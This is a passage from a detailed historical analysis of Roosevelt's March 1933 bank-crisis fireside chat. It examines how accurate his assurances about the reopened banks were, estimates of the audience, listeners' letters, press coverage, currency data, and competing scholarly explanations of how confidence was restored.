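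Roosevelt did not use the word "guarantee" in the address, and he opposed legislation for deposit insurance. But the government had created an implicit guarantee, an expectation that it would protect depositors although no law required it to. The public did not know about the telegram, but some people noticed the guarantee. On 11 March a *New York Times* headline read "Deposit Guarantee Seen in Bank Law". Two days later the paper reported that some bankers thought the government was guaranteeing deposits in the reopened banks "not officially but morally". Silber points out how close this is to the New York directors' own wording. He has no evidence of a leak but suspects a discreet one by Woodin, who had been one of those directors until 3 March.

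### Choosing the sound banks in five days

Roosevelt told listeners that the first banks to open were those the Treasury had already "found to be all right". Federal officials had to judge nearly 7,000 banks, including all 5,938 national banks and roughly a thousand state-chartered members of the Federal Reserve System. Awalt did not ask his chief examiners to start sorting the national banks until 8 March. They worked from earlier examinations, supplemented by telegraph and telephone, and carried out no new ones before the first reopenings.

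Wigmore objects that such a review could not have inspired much confidence because it was too fast, the information was out of date, and there were "no standards for judging which banks should reopen". The officers of the New York Reserve Bank complained at the time of "the impossibility of the task". They wrote that it was "not humanly possible" to appraise accurately the position of a group of New York banks with about $1 billion in deposits, because the banks' future depended almost entirely on the future of business.

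In Philadelphia, for example, the Reserve Bank's governor, George Norris, had 800 examination reports to read over a weekend. According to the historian Robert Fuller, whom Dighe cites, Norris instead made a list with the president of the Philadelphia National Bank of the banks they both thought were sound. In 1944 Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve lawyer, wrote to Ballantine asking what would have happened to public confidence if they had published the formula they finally used.

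Wigmore is right about the speed, but "no standards" goes too far. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, collected the mid-1932 balance sheets of nearly all American commercial banks and tested which features predicted a full reopening in March. Banks were more likely to reopen if they were larger, held more cash for each dollar of deposits, had more capital and had a smaller share of their assets in loans. These are sensible signs of health, so officials were following some common rules, even if nobody had written them down.

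The rules left many of the decisions unexplained. The model with all its variables classified 77.4 per cent of them correctly, but guessing that every bank reopened would have been right about 69 per cent of the time. Some of the model's errors reflect information that balance sheets do not contain. The Harriman National Bank in New York looked large and liquid on paper, and every statistical method the three economists tried predicted an early reopening, but officials kept it shut. It had been under criminal investigation since April 1932, and a court convicted its president of fraud in 1934.

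Besides soundness, Awalt wanted every community to have some banking service as far as possible, and he thought his first map of banks that could open unaided showed too few. He told a Senate committee that 2,600 national banks could open without the Emergency Banking Act and 5,000 with it. The Act made it easier to borrow against mortgages but did not improve the mortgages themselves, so for nearly half of those 5,000 banks "sound" meant something like "able to pay out cash if a Reserve Bank lends it".

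That is a reasonable definition if the loans are good, but many were not. Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, later wrote that "a great many unsound banks were allowed to resume business". Wyatt said some insolvent banks had opened and that officials had to restore them to solvency afterwards. Roosevelt's claim that the Treasury had found the banks sound therefore went beyond what officials knew. Awalt had tried to warn him on the Saturday that there might be exceptions.

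### Cash, but not for the frightened

The promise about withdrawals was accurate, though limited. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing made its first delivery of new notes within 24 hours of receiving the order, and chartered planes carried some of them around the country. The orders totaled about $2 billion, slightly more than the public had withdrawn in the four weeks before the holiday.

The word "legitimate" considerably limited the promise. Roosevelt told people that they would be able to use their money "conveniently at any time", but on the day of the address the Treasury issued a regulation forbidding a bank to pay out money when it believed in good faith that the customer meant to hoard it. The bank could demand a statement under oath before allowing a large or unusual withdrawal. Woodin also suggested that day that banks and customers limit transfers to necessary purposes until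 conditions were more normal.

Depositors could withdraw cash for wages or rent, but banks were supposed to refuse anyone who wanted it because he was still afraid, since the Treasury defined him as a hoarder. The five assurances were mainly for these frightened depositors. The promise to meet every legitimate call was easy to keep because the withdrawals that make up a run did not count as legitimate.

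Silber doubts that rules of this kind reassured anybody and thinks they were more likely to alarm people. They made little difference, because few people tried to withdraw large sums, but they gave the banks a second safeguard. Roosevelt mentioned it only in passing, and the printed text of his address omits it.

The promise also covered only paper money. Before the holiday a depositor could ask for gold, and many had. An executive order of 10 March barred banks from paying out gold without the Treasury's permission, and on 5 April Roosevelt ordered people to hand in the gold they held.

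### Three stages and "the same status"

Roosevelt kept to the timetable he had set out in a press statement, which the U.S. Government Printing Office collection dates to Saturday 11 March. Banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities would open on Monday, those in about 250 cities with a clearing house (an association through which local banks settle cheques) on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday. Jaremski and colleagues count 16,790 commercial banks in business on 6 March, of which 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of the month. Nearly 85 per cent of those reopened in the first week, which is about 10,000 banks, or 60 per cent of the 6 March total.

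The officials could not get through all the applications by Wednesday. Roosevelt had allowed for this by making the last stage subject to the government's "physical ability to complete its survey". On 15 March Woodin blamed the delay on overworked staff and repeated the President's assurance that a bank opening later had exactly the same status as one that opened earlier.

Whether that assurance was true depends on what "status" means. If "status" means the licence, the assurance was accurate for member banks, since the Treasury would license them only for unrestricted business. It was also fair to say of the three-day schedule, which set opening days by location, so that a healthy bank in a small town would open on Wednesday.

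But people were likely to hear it as a statement about the banks' health, and Saturday's press release had encouraged this by saying that nobody should infer that Monday's banks were "in any different condition as to soundness" from banks licensed later. As a general claim this was wrong. Officials had sorted the banks into three classes and planned to open the strongest first. They kept the ratings secret to avoid stigmatizing the others. At the end of March, Woodin announced that 265 national banks, with deposits of about $350 million, had reopened by the 25th after being "reorganized or strengthened". Those banks had needed strengthening, so they had been weaker than the ones that opened on time.

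The statistical evidence also shows that the features that predicted reopening in March were signs of strength. A late opening was therefore evidence of weakness, though unreliable for any particular bank, and depositors treated it as such. A revised abstract of *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* reports that deposits grew faster at quickly reopened banks than at comparable or even stronger banks that opened a few days or weeks later, and that the stigma lasted a decade. The assurance was partly untrue, and it failed to protect the sound but late banks it was meant to help.

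Woodin went further on 14 March, when he told the public not to deduce that banks with conservators were "necessarily in difficulties", since the aim was often to put them "in apple-pie order". The Comptroller had begun appointing these officials to take over banks' books and assets under Title II of the Act. Because Woodin said "necessarily", his statement was not false, but the first conservators had gone to the two big Detroit banks, which had been shut for a month.

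Roosevelt also claimed that no sound bank was "a dollar worse off" for having closed, and that the same was true of any bank that turned out not to be ready to reopen at once. Nobody could have known this, because nobody had examined the banks since they closed. If the stigma findings are right, the claim was false for many of the sound banks that opened late.

### Help for state banks

Roosevelt's assurance about state banks outside the Federal Reserve System had the weakest support of the five. These banks numbered about 11,000, more than half of the total. On 10 March the Treasury told the state superintendents of banks that neither it nor the Reserve Banks had "sufficient information" to consider these banks' applications, and left the decisions to the states. Two days later Roosevelt told listeners he was confident the states would be as careful as the national government, although he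 had no means of checking.

Roosevelt said that state banks outside the Federal Reserve System "can and will receive assistance from member banks" and from the RFC. No law required member banks to lend to them, and the new emergency loans from the Reserve Banks were for members only. When people asked on Monday how state banks would get currency, Woodin quoted the President's promise and then listed some indirect routes. A state bank could borrow from a Reserve Bank for up to 90 days if it had government bonds to pledge, or it could pass its paper through a member bank. Woodin added that he understood the RFC and the Reserve Banks wanted to be as helpful as possible.

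Roosevelt's promise that non-member state banks "can" receive help became fully true on 24 March, twelve days after he made it, when Congress passed an amendment that let the Reserve Banks lend to them directly. The state's banking department had to certify that a borrowing bank was sound, and the Reserve Bank had to examine it thoroughly.

By the end of March, 81 per cent of member banks had reopened without restrictions, but only 64 per cent of non-member state banks had, according to Jaremski and colleagues. About half the states also let banks open with limits on withdrawals, which the Treasury would not allow for member banks. Massachusetts at first limited withdrawals to $10, for food, fuel and medicine. Roosevelt had said that the state banks were "following the same course as the National banks". This was wrong for depositors in those states, and people with money in a state bank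 had more reason to worry than he acknowledged.

### The banks left closed

On 12 April, when the government's first round of licensing ended, 4,215 banks, about a quarter of the country's total, were still closed. They held nearly $4 billion, about a ninth of all deposits. Roosevelt had said that "some banks" would not be able to reopen without reorganization, which was literally true, but few listeners can have expected so many.

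Most of the closed banks were small, rural and state-chartered, and many small communities had no bank for months. While the banks were closed, their depositors had very limited access to their savings. A Treasury regulation of 18 March allowed unlicensed state member banks to pay out at most 5 per cent of what they owed, the same fraction offered to Michigan's depositors in February.

Dighe reports that of the 1,417 member banks still closed on 16 March, only 303 ended in receivership or liquidation, and that most of the others reopened with new capital or under new charters. At the end of 1933, 512 member banks and about 1,400 others, with $1.2 billion in deposits, still had no licence.

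Dighe traces what happened to the banks but gives no total for what their depositors finally lost. The loss was certainly far below $4 billion, since most of that money was in licensed banks by the end of the year. The $1.2 billion still tied up was about 3 per cent of the country's deposits, and liquidators would normally recover part of it by selling the banks' assets. Total losses could still have exceeded $1.2 billion, because depositors could also lose money in a bank that reopened. The Act allowed a reorganization plan to bind every depositor of a national bank, including those who had refused it, if the holders of 75 per cent of the affected claims agreed and the Comptroller approved. The Act excluded from that vote any claims that a plan would pay in full, so its drafters clearly expected some plans to pay less.

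The most candid part of the address was Roosevelt's refusal to promise that nobody would lose money. He weakened it by adding that there would be no losses "that possibly could be avoided", a claim that nobody could test and that was probably untrue, given how quickly the decisions were made. Still, a person whose bank stayed shut could not fairly say that the President had promised there would be no losses.

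### Safer than the mattress

Roosevelt phrased the mattress comparison as a fact, but it was a forecast. It turned out to be very nearly right, since very few people would have done better with a mattress. According to Wigmore, only 154 banks, with $126 million in deposits, closed in the rest of 1933. An average of 1,699 banks had suspended business each year from 1930 to 1932. The deposits in the 154 banks came to less than half of one per cent of what commercial banks held at the end of 1933, and their depositors would not have lost all of that money.

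Roosevelt's forecast came true even though the review had let through many weak banks. The best defence of Roosevelt is that his government could help make it come true. Silber argues that the Emergency Banking Act and the Reserve Banks' commitment to supply currency amounted to 100 per cent deposit insurance for the reopened banks. If so, deposits could be safe even in a weak bank. The examiners might have misjudged its mortgages, but the Reserve Bank would lend to it, the government would try to cover the Reserve Bank's loss, and the RFC could replace the missing capital. If depositors believed this and stayed calm, the bank would never need most of that support.

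Later events fit this account quite well. On 5 September Jones told the American Bankers' Association that half the banks represented in the room were insolvent. These banks had been open for months, and the RFC was still offering them capital.

The defence is limited because the guarantee was not law and its weakest point, the request to Congress, was never tested. If a Reserve Bank had refused to lend, a depositor could not have sued anyone on the basis of a radio address. Roosevelt's adviser Moley admitted that he and Woodin knew "how much of banking depended upon make-believe".

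It also covers only statements about what would happen to people's money. Roosevelt's statements about what officials had already found, or about the condition of banks that had not yet opened, were true or false when he made them, and later lending could not change that. He could have left most of them out. He would have described the policy more accurately by saying that the examiners had worked quickly and might have made mistakes, but that the government would support every bank it licensed. That would also have come close to announcing the deposit guarantee that he did not want to enact.

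## How listeners, newspapers and depositors responded in March 1933

### Where the figure of 60 million listeners comes from

On the Sunday night, depositors could hear Roosevelt's promises only on a radio, their own or somebody else's. Newspapers and radio stations had publicized the address, and Harris says all the major networks carried it, meaning NBC Red, NBC Blue and CBS. The usual estimate is that 60 million people heard it. The Digital Library of Georgia repeats that number and credits Wikipedia. An Encyclopedia.com article, *Fireside Chats*, gives more of the basis for the estimate: about 150 stations, an estimated 20 million homes and "perhaps sixty million" people.

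The estimate of 60 million listeners in 20 million homes uses three people to a home, a common assumption in the radio business and the ratio Time used in about 1940 to estimate the country's daily audience. The figure of 20 million homes is weaker. About 60 per cent of households had a radio in 1933, according to *Feeling Political Through the Radio* (Amico, 2022), a study of the emotions in the chats and in listeners' replies. Time counted 33 million American homes in 1940, and 60 per cent of that is slightly under 20 million. There were fewer homes in 1933, so the estimate requires every radio household in the country to have been listening.

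The 20 million figure may have been the number of radio sets in the United States. *World's Listeners*, an August 1933 newspaper item in Papers Past, put the world total at 40 million sets, nearly half of them in the United States. If 20 million was the number of sets, the 60 million were the people who could have heard Roosevelt at home, and later writers reported them as his actual audience.

The actual audience was probably smaller. APM Reports (2014) puts the peak audience for any of Roosevelt's chats at about 70 per cent of listeners. Amico reports that 79 per cent of all Americans heard the chat two days after Pearl Harbor, but by then about 90 per cent of homes had a radio and the country was at war. If 70 per cent of radio homes tuned in on 12 March 1933, with three people in each, Roosevelt had about 40 million listeners, or a third of the population. This is a rough guess, since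 neighbours also came in to listen.

The broadcast aired at seven in the evening in California, and Virginia Miller of Sierra Madre wrote to Roosevelt that many of her acquaintances had missed it. They were coming home from a Sunday outing, or on their way to church or "a place of amusement". She suggested that he speak for a few minutes before a popular weekday programme instead.

Radio ownership varied widely between states. In the 1930 census, 36 per cent of households had a set. The share was 62.5 per cent in New Jersey and 5.3 per cent in Mississippi (Pedemonte, 2020, *Fireside Chats*, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper). Ownership grew quickly after 1930, but a Mississippi farmer in 1933 was still much less likely than a New Jersey clerk to hear the President explain what had happened to the banks.

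People without a radio could listen at somebody else's home. *Letters to Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (Smith, 2014) includes a letter describing neighbours without radios who dropped in at a small chicken ranch to hear the chat of September 1934. Some cinemas stopped the film for a chat and restarted it afterwards, according to APM Reports, though this account covers the chats in general rather than the one in March 1933.

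Most people who missed the broadcast would have learned of it from a newspaper. The White House had prepared mimeographed copies of the speech for reporters, and according to HistoryNet, Roosevelt read from one of these smudged sheets when his staff could not find his own copy. The *New York Times* printed the text the next morning, before most of the country's banks were due to open. But Miller mentioned that many people had stopped taking a newspaper.

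### What people wrote to the President

Listeners sent Roosevelt many letters and telegrams. Smith says he received an average of more than 8,000 items a day, against 800 for Hoover, and that a single chat could bring in about 450,000. According to the Encyclopedia.com article, 40,000 letters after a broadcast was not unusual. These figures cover his presidency as a whole, and none is a count for the first address. The 450,000 equals about eight weeks of his average mail, so it must come from an exceptional occasion.

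Kiewe devotes a chapter of his book to the citizens' letters, and Lawrence and Cornelia Levine published a large selection from all the chats in *The People and the President* (2002). A few of the letters address whether people would withdraw their money. Viola Hazelberger, a high school student in Minneapolis, wrote on the Sunday night that she had decided to take her money out as soon as the city's banks reopened, but changed her mind after hearing Roosevelt say it would be safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. Her letter is one of five in History Matters' *You have a marvelous radio voice, distinct and clear*.

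Another account comes from Frank Cregg, a justice of the New York Supreme Court, who had several neighbours at his house in Syracuse that evening. Some were "frantic" and hoped Roosevelt would say something that would let them withdraw their life savings. When he finished, Cregg wrote, they all said in unison, "We are saved", and the frantic ones declared that they would leave their money in the banks. The unison reply sounds embellished, but the neighbours did hear one another say that they would not withdraw. In Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank run, a nervous depositor needs to know what other depositors will do and usually cannot find out.

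Many letter writers praised Roosevelt's explanation, but they seldom repeated any of it. Miller called it "splendid". Mary Woodruff, from a Republican town in Pennsylvania, asked him to "keep on talking to us in one-syllable words". In the *J. F. Bando Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1933), a Brooklyn listener wrote that he felt the President had "walked into my home, sat down" and explained how he was tackling the job. Hazelberger said she had regained her faith in the banks because of Roosevelt's "earnest beliefs", which explains why she trusted him but doesn't show that she had followed his argument. Amico found that writers in the Levines' collection most often called Roosevelt's tone "sincere", followed by "honest", "earnest" and "frank".

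Only one of the five History Matters letters draws on Roosevelt's explanation of how banks work, and it comes from the least satisfied writer. Eugene Krell of St. Louis agreed that the banking system would be stable, but asked, "Then what?" Roosevelt had reminded listeners that banks must invest their depositors' money. Krell saw that a bank safe for depositors might still be of little use to borrowers. He asked what careful banker would now risk that money on a business, and whether an able merchant could get a loan. He compared the rescue of the banks to an ant removing one grain from a huge granary.

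Other letters had little to do with deposits. Josie D'Natale of Chicago had been out of work for three years and was living with her four children in very bad conditions, so she is unlikely to have had much money in a bank. She cried as she listened and said her "heart felt good". Fred Mohrbacher, writing from a farming district of Pennsylvania, told Roosevelt that the horses would be back at the plough in the morning. Newton Fetter, a minister in Cambridge, Massachusetts, listened with a group of students and wrote that they now felt part of the government and had "some responsibility". Amico, who quotes all three, takes such letters as evidence that the chat gave people confidence in themselves as well as in the government. The letters do show this for their writers, but people who felt more confident after Sunday's chat could still have wanted to withdraw their money on Monday.

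The March letters that Amico and History Matters quote contain little open hostility. The angry letters in Smith's selection all date from 1934 or later. In one from 1935, Raymond Click of Ohio called the chats "glorified propaganda" and said he was ashamed that he had once had some faith in Roosevelt. But Smith's earliest letter is from October 1933, so his selection cannot show whether anyone was angry in March.

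Another reason customers of banks that stayed closed are missing is that the letters were written too early. The five History Matters letters date from 12 to 15 March, when a depositor in a small town could still reasonably expect his bank to open soon. The responses Amico uses all came within two weeks of a broadcast. More than 4,000 banks were still closed a month after the first broadcast, so a customer who waited to see whether his bank would open before complaining would have written too late to be included. The closest to a letter from someone who lost money in a closed bank is from F. B. Graham and his wife in Dubuque, Iowa, who had lost what little they had in the Depression. They wrote the day after the address that Roosevelt had left them "his courage, his faith".

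### Why the letters cannot measure opinion

Bando explained the main difficulty himself. He felt "the utter futility" of writing to a President, and said that only a very special occasion or personality could make him write to any public official. If he had found the address dull or unconvincing, he would probably have told his family and not written to Roosevelt.

If the address persuaded only a quarter of its listeners, but they were ten times as likely to write as everyone else, about 77 per cent of the letters would be favourable. The bias could also run the other way, since anger makes people write too. More letters would not correct the bias, because the proportion of favourable letters would be the same with 4,000 letters as with 400,000.

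Archivists and editors then make further selections. An unknown number of the letters Roosevelt received are lost. The Levines chose letters they considered representative of American attitudes at the time of each chat, so they needed some prior idea of those attitudes. Later writers have often chosen the same letters. Those from Cregg, Green (who praised Roosevelt's radio voice from his easy chair in Cincinnati) and Miller appear in both Amico and History Matters, and the words Pedemonte quotes from an anonymous citizen are the same as Bando's. Readers who see these letters in several books may overestimate how much evidence they have seen.

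Some evidence suggests that the letter writers came from many occupations. In a sample from five days in March 1934, almost half were labourers, 17 per cent were businessmen, 15 per cent farmers and 14 per cent clerical workers. This counters the suspicion that only educated people wrote to the White House, but it does not show whether the labourers who wrote thought like those who did not. Praise from Republicans does not settle the question either, because writers who mention that they belong to the other party usually do so to give their praise more weight.

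Roosevelt trusted his mail and told reporters that he was "more closely in touch with public opinion" than anyone in the room. His staff read all the responses to the chats and he read some of them, so he knew a good deal about the people who wrote to him. The letters show how reassurance worked on the people it reached, and they prove that some depositors who had meant to withdraw their money changed their minds that night. Professor Buzzkill's *FDR's Fireside Chat 1*, a podcast page with the text of the address, says that popular accounts romanticize how people received the chats, but that most people probably were calmed. That is a reasonable guess, though the letters alone could not establish it.

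### The newspapers and the queues

The first press reaction was very warm. On the Monday, the *Christian Science Monitor* called the broadcast "quite possibly the most remarkable address ever made by any President", according to Silber. It also praised Roosevelt, figuratively, for speaking "in words of only one syllable". The humorist Will Rogers joked, "He made everyone understand it, even the bankers."

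The newspapers' warmth may have come partly from relief, or from a wish not to disturb depositors on the morning the banks reopened. Partisanship probably doesn't explain it, since Pedemonte notes that conservatives owned many newspapers.

The *Monitor* also made Roosevelt's promise firmer than it was. He had said that people would find they could get their money when they wanted it "for all legitimate purposes", but the version Silber quotes from the paper omits those last four words. Newspapers carried the message to people who had missed the broadcast, but they could leave out its conditions.

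When banks in the Reserve Bank cities opened on Monday 13 March, the day after the chat, people queued to deposit money. The *New York Times* described "a general 'run'" to deposit in New York and reported the same in the other Reserve Bank cities. The *Chicago Tribune* ran the headline "City Recovers Confidence as 34 Banks Open". On Tuesday the banks in the clearing-house cities opened too, and the *Times* reported that currency "poured in". Bankers said that if this continued, they would need comparatively little of the new emergency currency. By Thursday the *Tribune* was reporting "deposits everywhere exceeding withdrawals".

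These reports are good evidence that no new run began in the big cities, since crowds demanding cash would have been hard to miss or conceal. They are weaker evidence about why people were depositing. The *Times* said on Wednesday that the money came from private hoards "and from the tills of business houses". Shopkeepers had been unable to bank their takings for a week or more, and a grocer with a full cash drawer would have gone to the bank the day it reopened, whatever he thought of the President. His deposit shows that he was willing to trust the bank, which he might not have been on the Friday before the holiday. But the headline about "restored faith" better describes someone who brought back notes he had been hiding since February.

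The reporters were also describing only the banks that opened first. Nobody could queue to deposit money at a bank that was still shut.

### How much money came back

The weekly figures for currency in circulation cover the whole country, so they do not depend on where reporters went. In Silber's series, the total rose by $1.78 billion in the four weeks to 8 March, then fell for months.

| Wednesday | Currency in circulation ($ billion) | Fall since 8 March ($ billion) | Share of the earlier rise reversed |
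|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 7.25 | – | – |
| 15 March | 6.98 | 0.27 | 15% |
| 22 March | 6.32 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 29 March | 6.07 | 1.18 | 66% |
| 26 April | 5.71 | 1.54 | 87% |
| 31 May | 5.53 | 1.72 | 97% |
| 14 June | 5.44 | 1.81 | 102% |

More than half of the increase had disappeared within ten days of the address, and two thirds, or $1.18 billion, by the end of the month. The rest took until June. Seasonal changes do not explain the fall. Silber compared the same weeks of March in the three previous years and found small changes in both directions, the largest a drop of $0.11 billion in 1932.

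Currency returned a little later than the headlines suggest. The amount in circulation fell by only $0.27 billion in the week to 15 March, the week of the famous queues, but four days of that week had passed before the banks began to reopen. The largest fall, $0.66 billion, came in the following week, when many more banks were open. Part of the delay came from the way the Federal Reserve counts currency. It treats currency as in circulation when it is outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks, so a $20 note deposited on Tuesday stayed in the figures until the commercial bank sent it on to its Reserve Bank.

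Under the same definition, cash in commercial banks' vaults counts as currency in circulation. Banks had stocked up on cash during the panic, as the country banks around Chicago did, and could send the surplus back once they no longer feared a run. Some of the $1.18 billion was therefore probably banks' own precautionary cash, so it is slightly inaccurate to say, much as Silber does, that the public returned two thirds of its hoard. Even so, a bank would not have parted with this cash if its customers had been lining up to withdraw.

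The $0.60 billion still out on 29 March is just as hard to interpret. Some of it must have belonged to people who were not reassured. Some belonged to customers of closed banks, who had to buy everything with cash because they could not pay by cheque. They might have kept their notes at home even if they trusted Roosevelt completely.

The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. The $1.18 billion could have come from about 2.4 million people returning an average of $500, or from nearly 24 million returning an average of $50. The totals are net figures, so a withdrawal in Ohio could cancel out a deposit in New York.

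The $1.18 billion is a poor measure of the change in public confidence, and possibly too low, because it leaves out people who simply kept their money in the bank. The address may have affected these people most. Hazelberger's savings were already in the bank, and so, it seems, were those of Cregg's frantic neighbours. By leaving their money there, they helped the reopening as much as people who returned cash. Nobody knows how much more cash would have gone if people had started withdrawing again on the 13th.

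The weekly totals do not show why people deposited money. Someone who deposited $100 on 14 March may have heard Roosevelt, read his words in the newspaper, seen the queue outside the bank or needed to pay a bill by cheque. The totals are also national, so they cannot be compared with radio ownership in each state. If cash had come back as quickly in Mississippi, where few homes had a radio, as in New Jersey, it would be harder to believe that hearing Roosevelt's voice made much difference.

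## Whether the words or the guarantee restored confidence

The return of cash in March 1933 does not show why people brought it back, so scholars argue about the cause from other evidence. The economic concepts of cheap talk and credible commitment help in comparing their explanations. The governors' denials in February were cheap talk, whereas a credible commitment is a promise backed by resources, law or penalties that make keeping it likely.

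Roosevelt's address was also mostly what game theorists call cheap talk, because any president could have said the same words with nothing behind them. Such talk can still work when the speaker and the listeners want the same thing, and nearly every depositor wanted the run to end, as long as the others stayed calm too.

### Four explanations

Frederick Lewis Allen, a social historian who had lived through the crisis, gave the speech a large role in his account, *Since Yesterday* (1939). He called it "quiet, uncondescending, clear, and confident", and wrote that Roosevelt "seemed to believe in them and was giving them action". Allen also thought the reopening might have failed if people had realized that nobody could separate the sound banks from the unsound in a few days. Silber quotes these passages and takes Allen to mean that most people cared only about how the President spoke, which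 goes a little too far, since Allen also mentioned action.

Other writers went further than Allen. According to Dighe, the economic historian Broadus Mitchell wrote in 1947 that Roosevelt's words and tone did more than "any quantity of statutes and Treasury mechanism". Jonathan Alter's *The Defining Moment* (2006) and Kiewe's book on the address also stress Roosevelt's skill as a communicator.

On this view, Roosevelt's words restored confidence without a binding commitment behind them. Defenders of this view have to explain why Hoover and Governor Ritchie failed with similar arguments. One answer is that people trusted the new President more. After the inaugural address, eight days before the chat, Will Rogers wrote that "the whole country is with him". But if Roosevelt succeeded because of that trust, his standing with the public deserves more of the credit than his explanation of banking.

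Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore gave the speech almost no part in *The End of One Big Deflation* (1990). They argued that the bank holiday "contained bad news about the health of the economy", and that recovery came only when Roosevelt's commitment to inflation and a cheaper dollar became clear later in his first hundred days. If they are right, the address did little for the economy and may even have sent the wrong message, since Roosevelt assured listeners that the new notes were "not fiat currency".

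Temin and Wigmore, however, were explaining the end of the deflation, and the cause they identified came too late to explain the calm at the banks. They described the administration's first month as a time of preparation, but by 5 April, just after that month ended, the public and the banks had already reversed 72 per cent of the rise in currency during the panic.

Wigmore's earlier article on the banks, *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (1987), emphasized international causes of both the crisis and the calm that followed. People had demanded gold partly because they expected Roosevelt to devalue the dollar, and the government ended that demand by making gold withdrawals illegal. Once depositors could take out only paper money, expecting a devaluation gave them no reason to withdraw, because it would reduce the value of banknotes and deposits equally. The ban had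 this effect without any need for a speech, but it only removed a reason to withdraw. Dighe objects that it does not explain why so many people queued to deposit ordinary money.

Silber credits the government's implicit guarantee of deposits in the reopened banks with restoring confidence. Without the Emergency Banking Act, he writes, the President's words "could not have carried the day". In his 2007 draft, he linked this argument to Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which a believable guarantee removes depositors' reason to run.

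Silber still sees a role for the speech, which he calls "double-barreled", with one message for the general public and another for people who understood finance. The second group could have told everyone else that the promises were empty, but the new currency gave them a reason not to. This fits the 1939 account of Roosevelt's adviser Raymond Moley, who wrote that the planners wanted to win over conservative business and banking leaders first and, through them, the public.

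Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta (2021) stress the legitimacy of bank supervision, arguing that people returned to the banks because they accepted the government's examiners as fit judges of which ones should open. Dighe had argued similarly ten years earlier that if depositors feared their banks were insolvent, they needed to trust the banks that reopened, and extra banknotes alone would not have been enough. On this view, the speech mattered because Roosevelt told the country about the examiners' review and vouched for it.

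The review was hasty, and many weak banks passed it. The supervision account could still be right, since people can accept a flawed process if they do not know about the flaws. Dighe points out that even the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Week* did not question the review. But the account then relies on the same ignorance that Allen noticed in 1939.

### Who knew about the guarantee

Silber's explanation holds only if depositors, or at least the people they listened to, knew that the government would stand behind the banks. Some did before Roosevelt spoke. On 10 March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that reopened banks could get the cash they needed from the Reserve Banks under Title IV of the new Act. The *New York Times* based its 11 March headline about a deposit guarantee on the views of officials in one of the departments concerned. The *Times* also reminded readers that the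 government had issued about $386 million of emergency currency in 1914, and Silber argues that its success then made the new promise more believable.

The clearest statement that bankers saw a guarantee, "not officially but morally", appeared in a report on 13 March, the morning after the broadcast. The bankers had apparently talked to the reporter on the Sunday, but it is not clear from the story that they did so before the President spoke at 10 p.m. The report is therefore good evidence that some bankers believed there was a guarantee when the banks reopened, but weaker evidence that they believed it before the broadcast.

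This evidence shows what bankers, officials and the readers of two New York newspapers could have known. Silber concedes that most Americans did not read the *Times* and so missed its reports of a guarantee. Moley's strategy suggests how the guarantee could have worked without their knowing about it. A company treasurer who believed in it would have left a large balance in the bank, and a local banker who believed in it would have sounded confident to his customers. This is plausible, but Silber does not document it in any town. The letters to Roosevelt contain little about the powers of the Reserve Banks.

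### What share prices can show

Silber's statistical evidence comes from the stock market. The New York Stock Exchange closed after trading on Friday 3 March and reopened on Wednesday 15 March, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average finished 15.34 per cent higher. That was the largest one-day percentage rise on record, though it reflected twelve days of news.

To allow for the long gap, Silber asked how far prices would normally have drifted over the eight weekday sessions from 6 to 15 March. In the four months after Roosevelt's election, the standard deviation of the Dow's daily change, a measure of its usual size, was 2.48 per cent. Random daily changes partly cancel out, so over eight days the standard deviation grows by the square root of eight, to about 7.0 per cent. The rise of 15.34 per cent is 14.27 per cent in the continuously compounded form that the test uses, and

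14.27 ÷ (2.48 × √8) = 2.03.

A change this large, up or down, would occur by chance about one time in 25. Silber got values between 2.22 and 3.23 from three broader share indexes, so the result does not depend on using the Dow.

The result depends more on which period counts as normal. Shares had been more volatile earlier in 1932, with a daily standard deviation of 3.45 per cent. Using that figure, the Dow's result falls to about 1.46, which chance could easily produce. Silber tested whether the two periods differed, found that they did, and used the later one. That is reasonable, though a banking collapse might itself have made prices more volatile than they were in the winter.

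Temin and Wigmore read the market differently, writing that stock, bond, foreign exchange and commodity markets were "quiet and little changed" in Roosevelt's first month, and that the main rise ran from March to July, as the dollar fell. Silber is right that "quiet" does not describe the record jump on 15 March, but Temin and Wigmore have a point about the longer recovery. According to Jaremski and colleagues, the Dow had nearly doubled by the end of June, so that jump made up less than a fifth of the total rise.

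Even if the jump reflects relief about the banks, it does not show what caused the relief. The *Times* interpreted the jump as approval of the steps that "the President and Congress" had taken, and the *Wall Street Journal* credited the Emergency Banking Act. The *Chicago Tribune* also mentioned Roosevelt's bill to cut federal spending by $500 million and another to legalize and tax beer. Investors had all this news to react to at once, as well as two days of queues at the reopened banks. Comparing prices on Saturday 11 March and Monday 13 March might have measured the speech's effect, but the exchange was closed on both days.

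### The threat to name gold hoarders

Some people returned money because the government had threatened them. On Wednesday 8 March, four days before the address, the Federal Reserve announced that on the 15th it would publish the names of people who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and not returned it. Dighe reports that people began bringing gold to the banks, apparently because they feared the publicity, even though holding it was still legal. The flow became a "gold rush" after Congress passed the Act on Thursday and Roosevelt restricted gold payments on Friday. People could deposit money while the banks were closed because the holiday rules let the Treasury allow special accounts for it.

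Jaremski and colleagues, using the Federal Reserve's annual report, say that $370 million in gold coin and gold certificates (notes that the holder could exchange for gold) was deposited between 4 and 15 March. Another $260 million followed in the second half of the month. Dighe says that gold made up more than half of the money returned by the end of March. Some of the gold may have come from the banks' own vaults, since on 7 March the Treasury had told member banks to take their gold to the Reserve Banks.

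This weakens the case that the speech restored confidence in the first week. The $370 million of gold is more than the entire $270 million fall in currency in circulation in the week to 15 March. The two periods do not match exactly, but gold could account for all of the early return, and much of that gold was on its way before Roosevelt went on the air.

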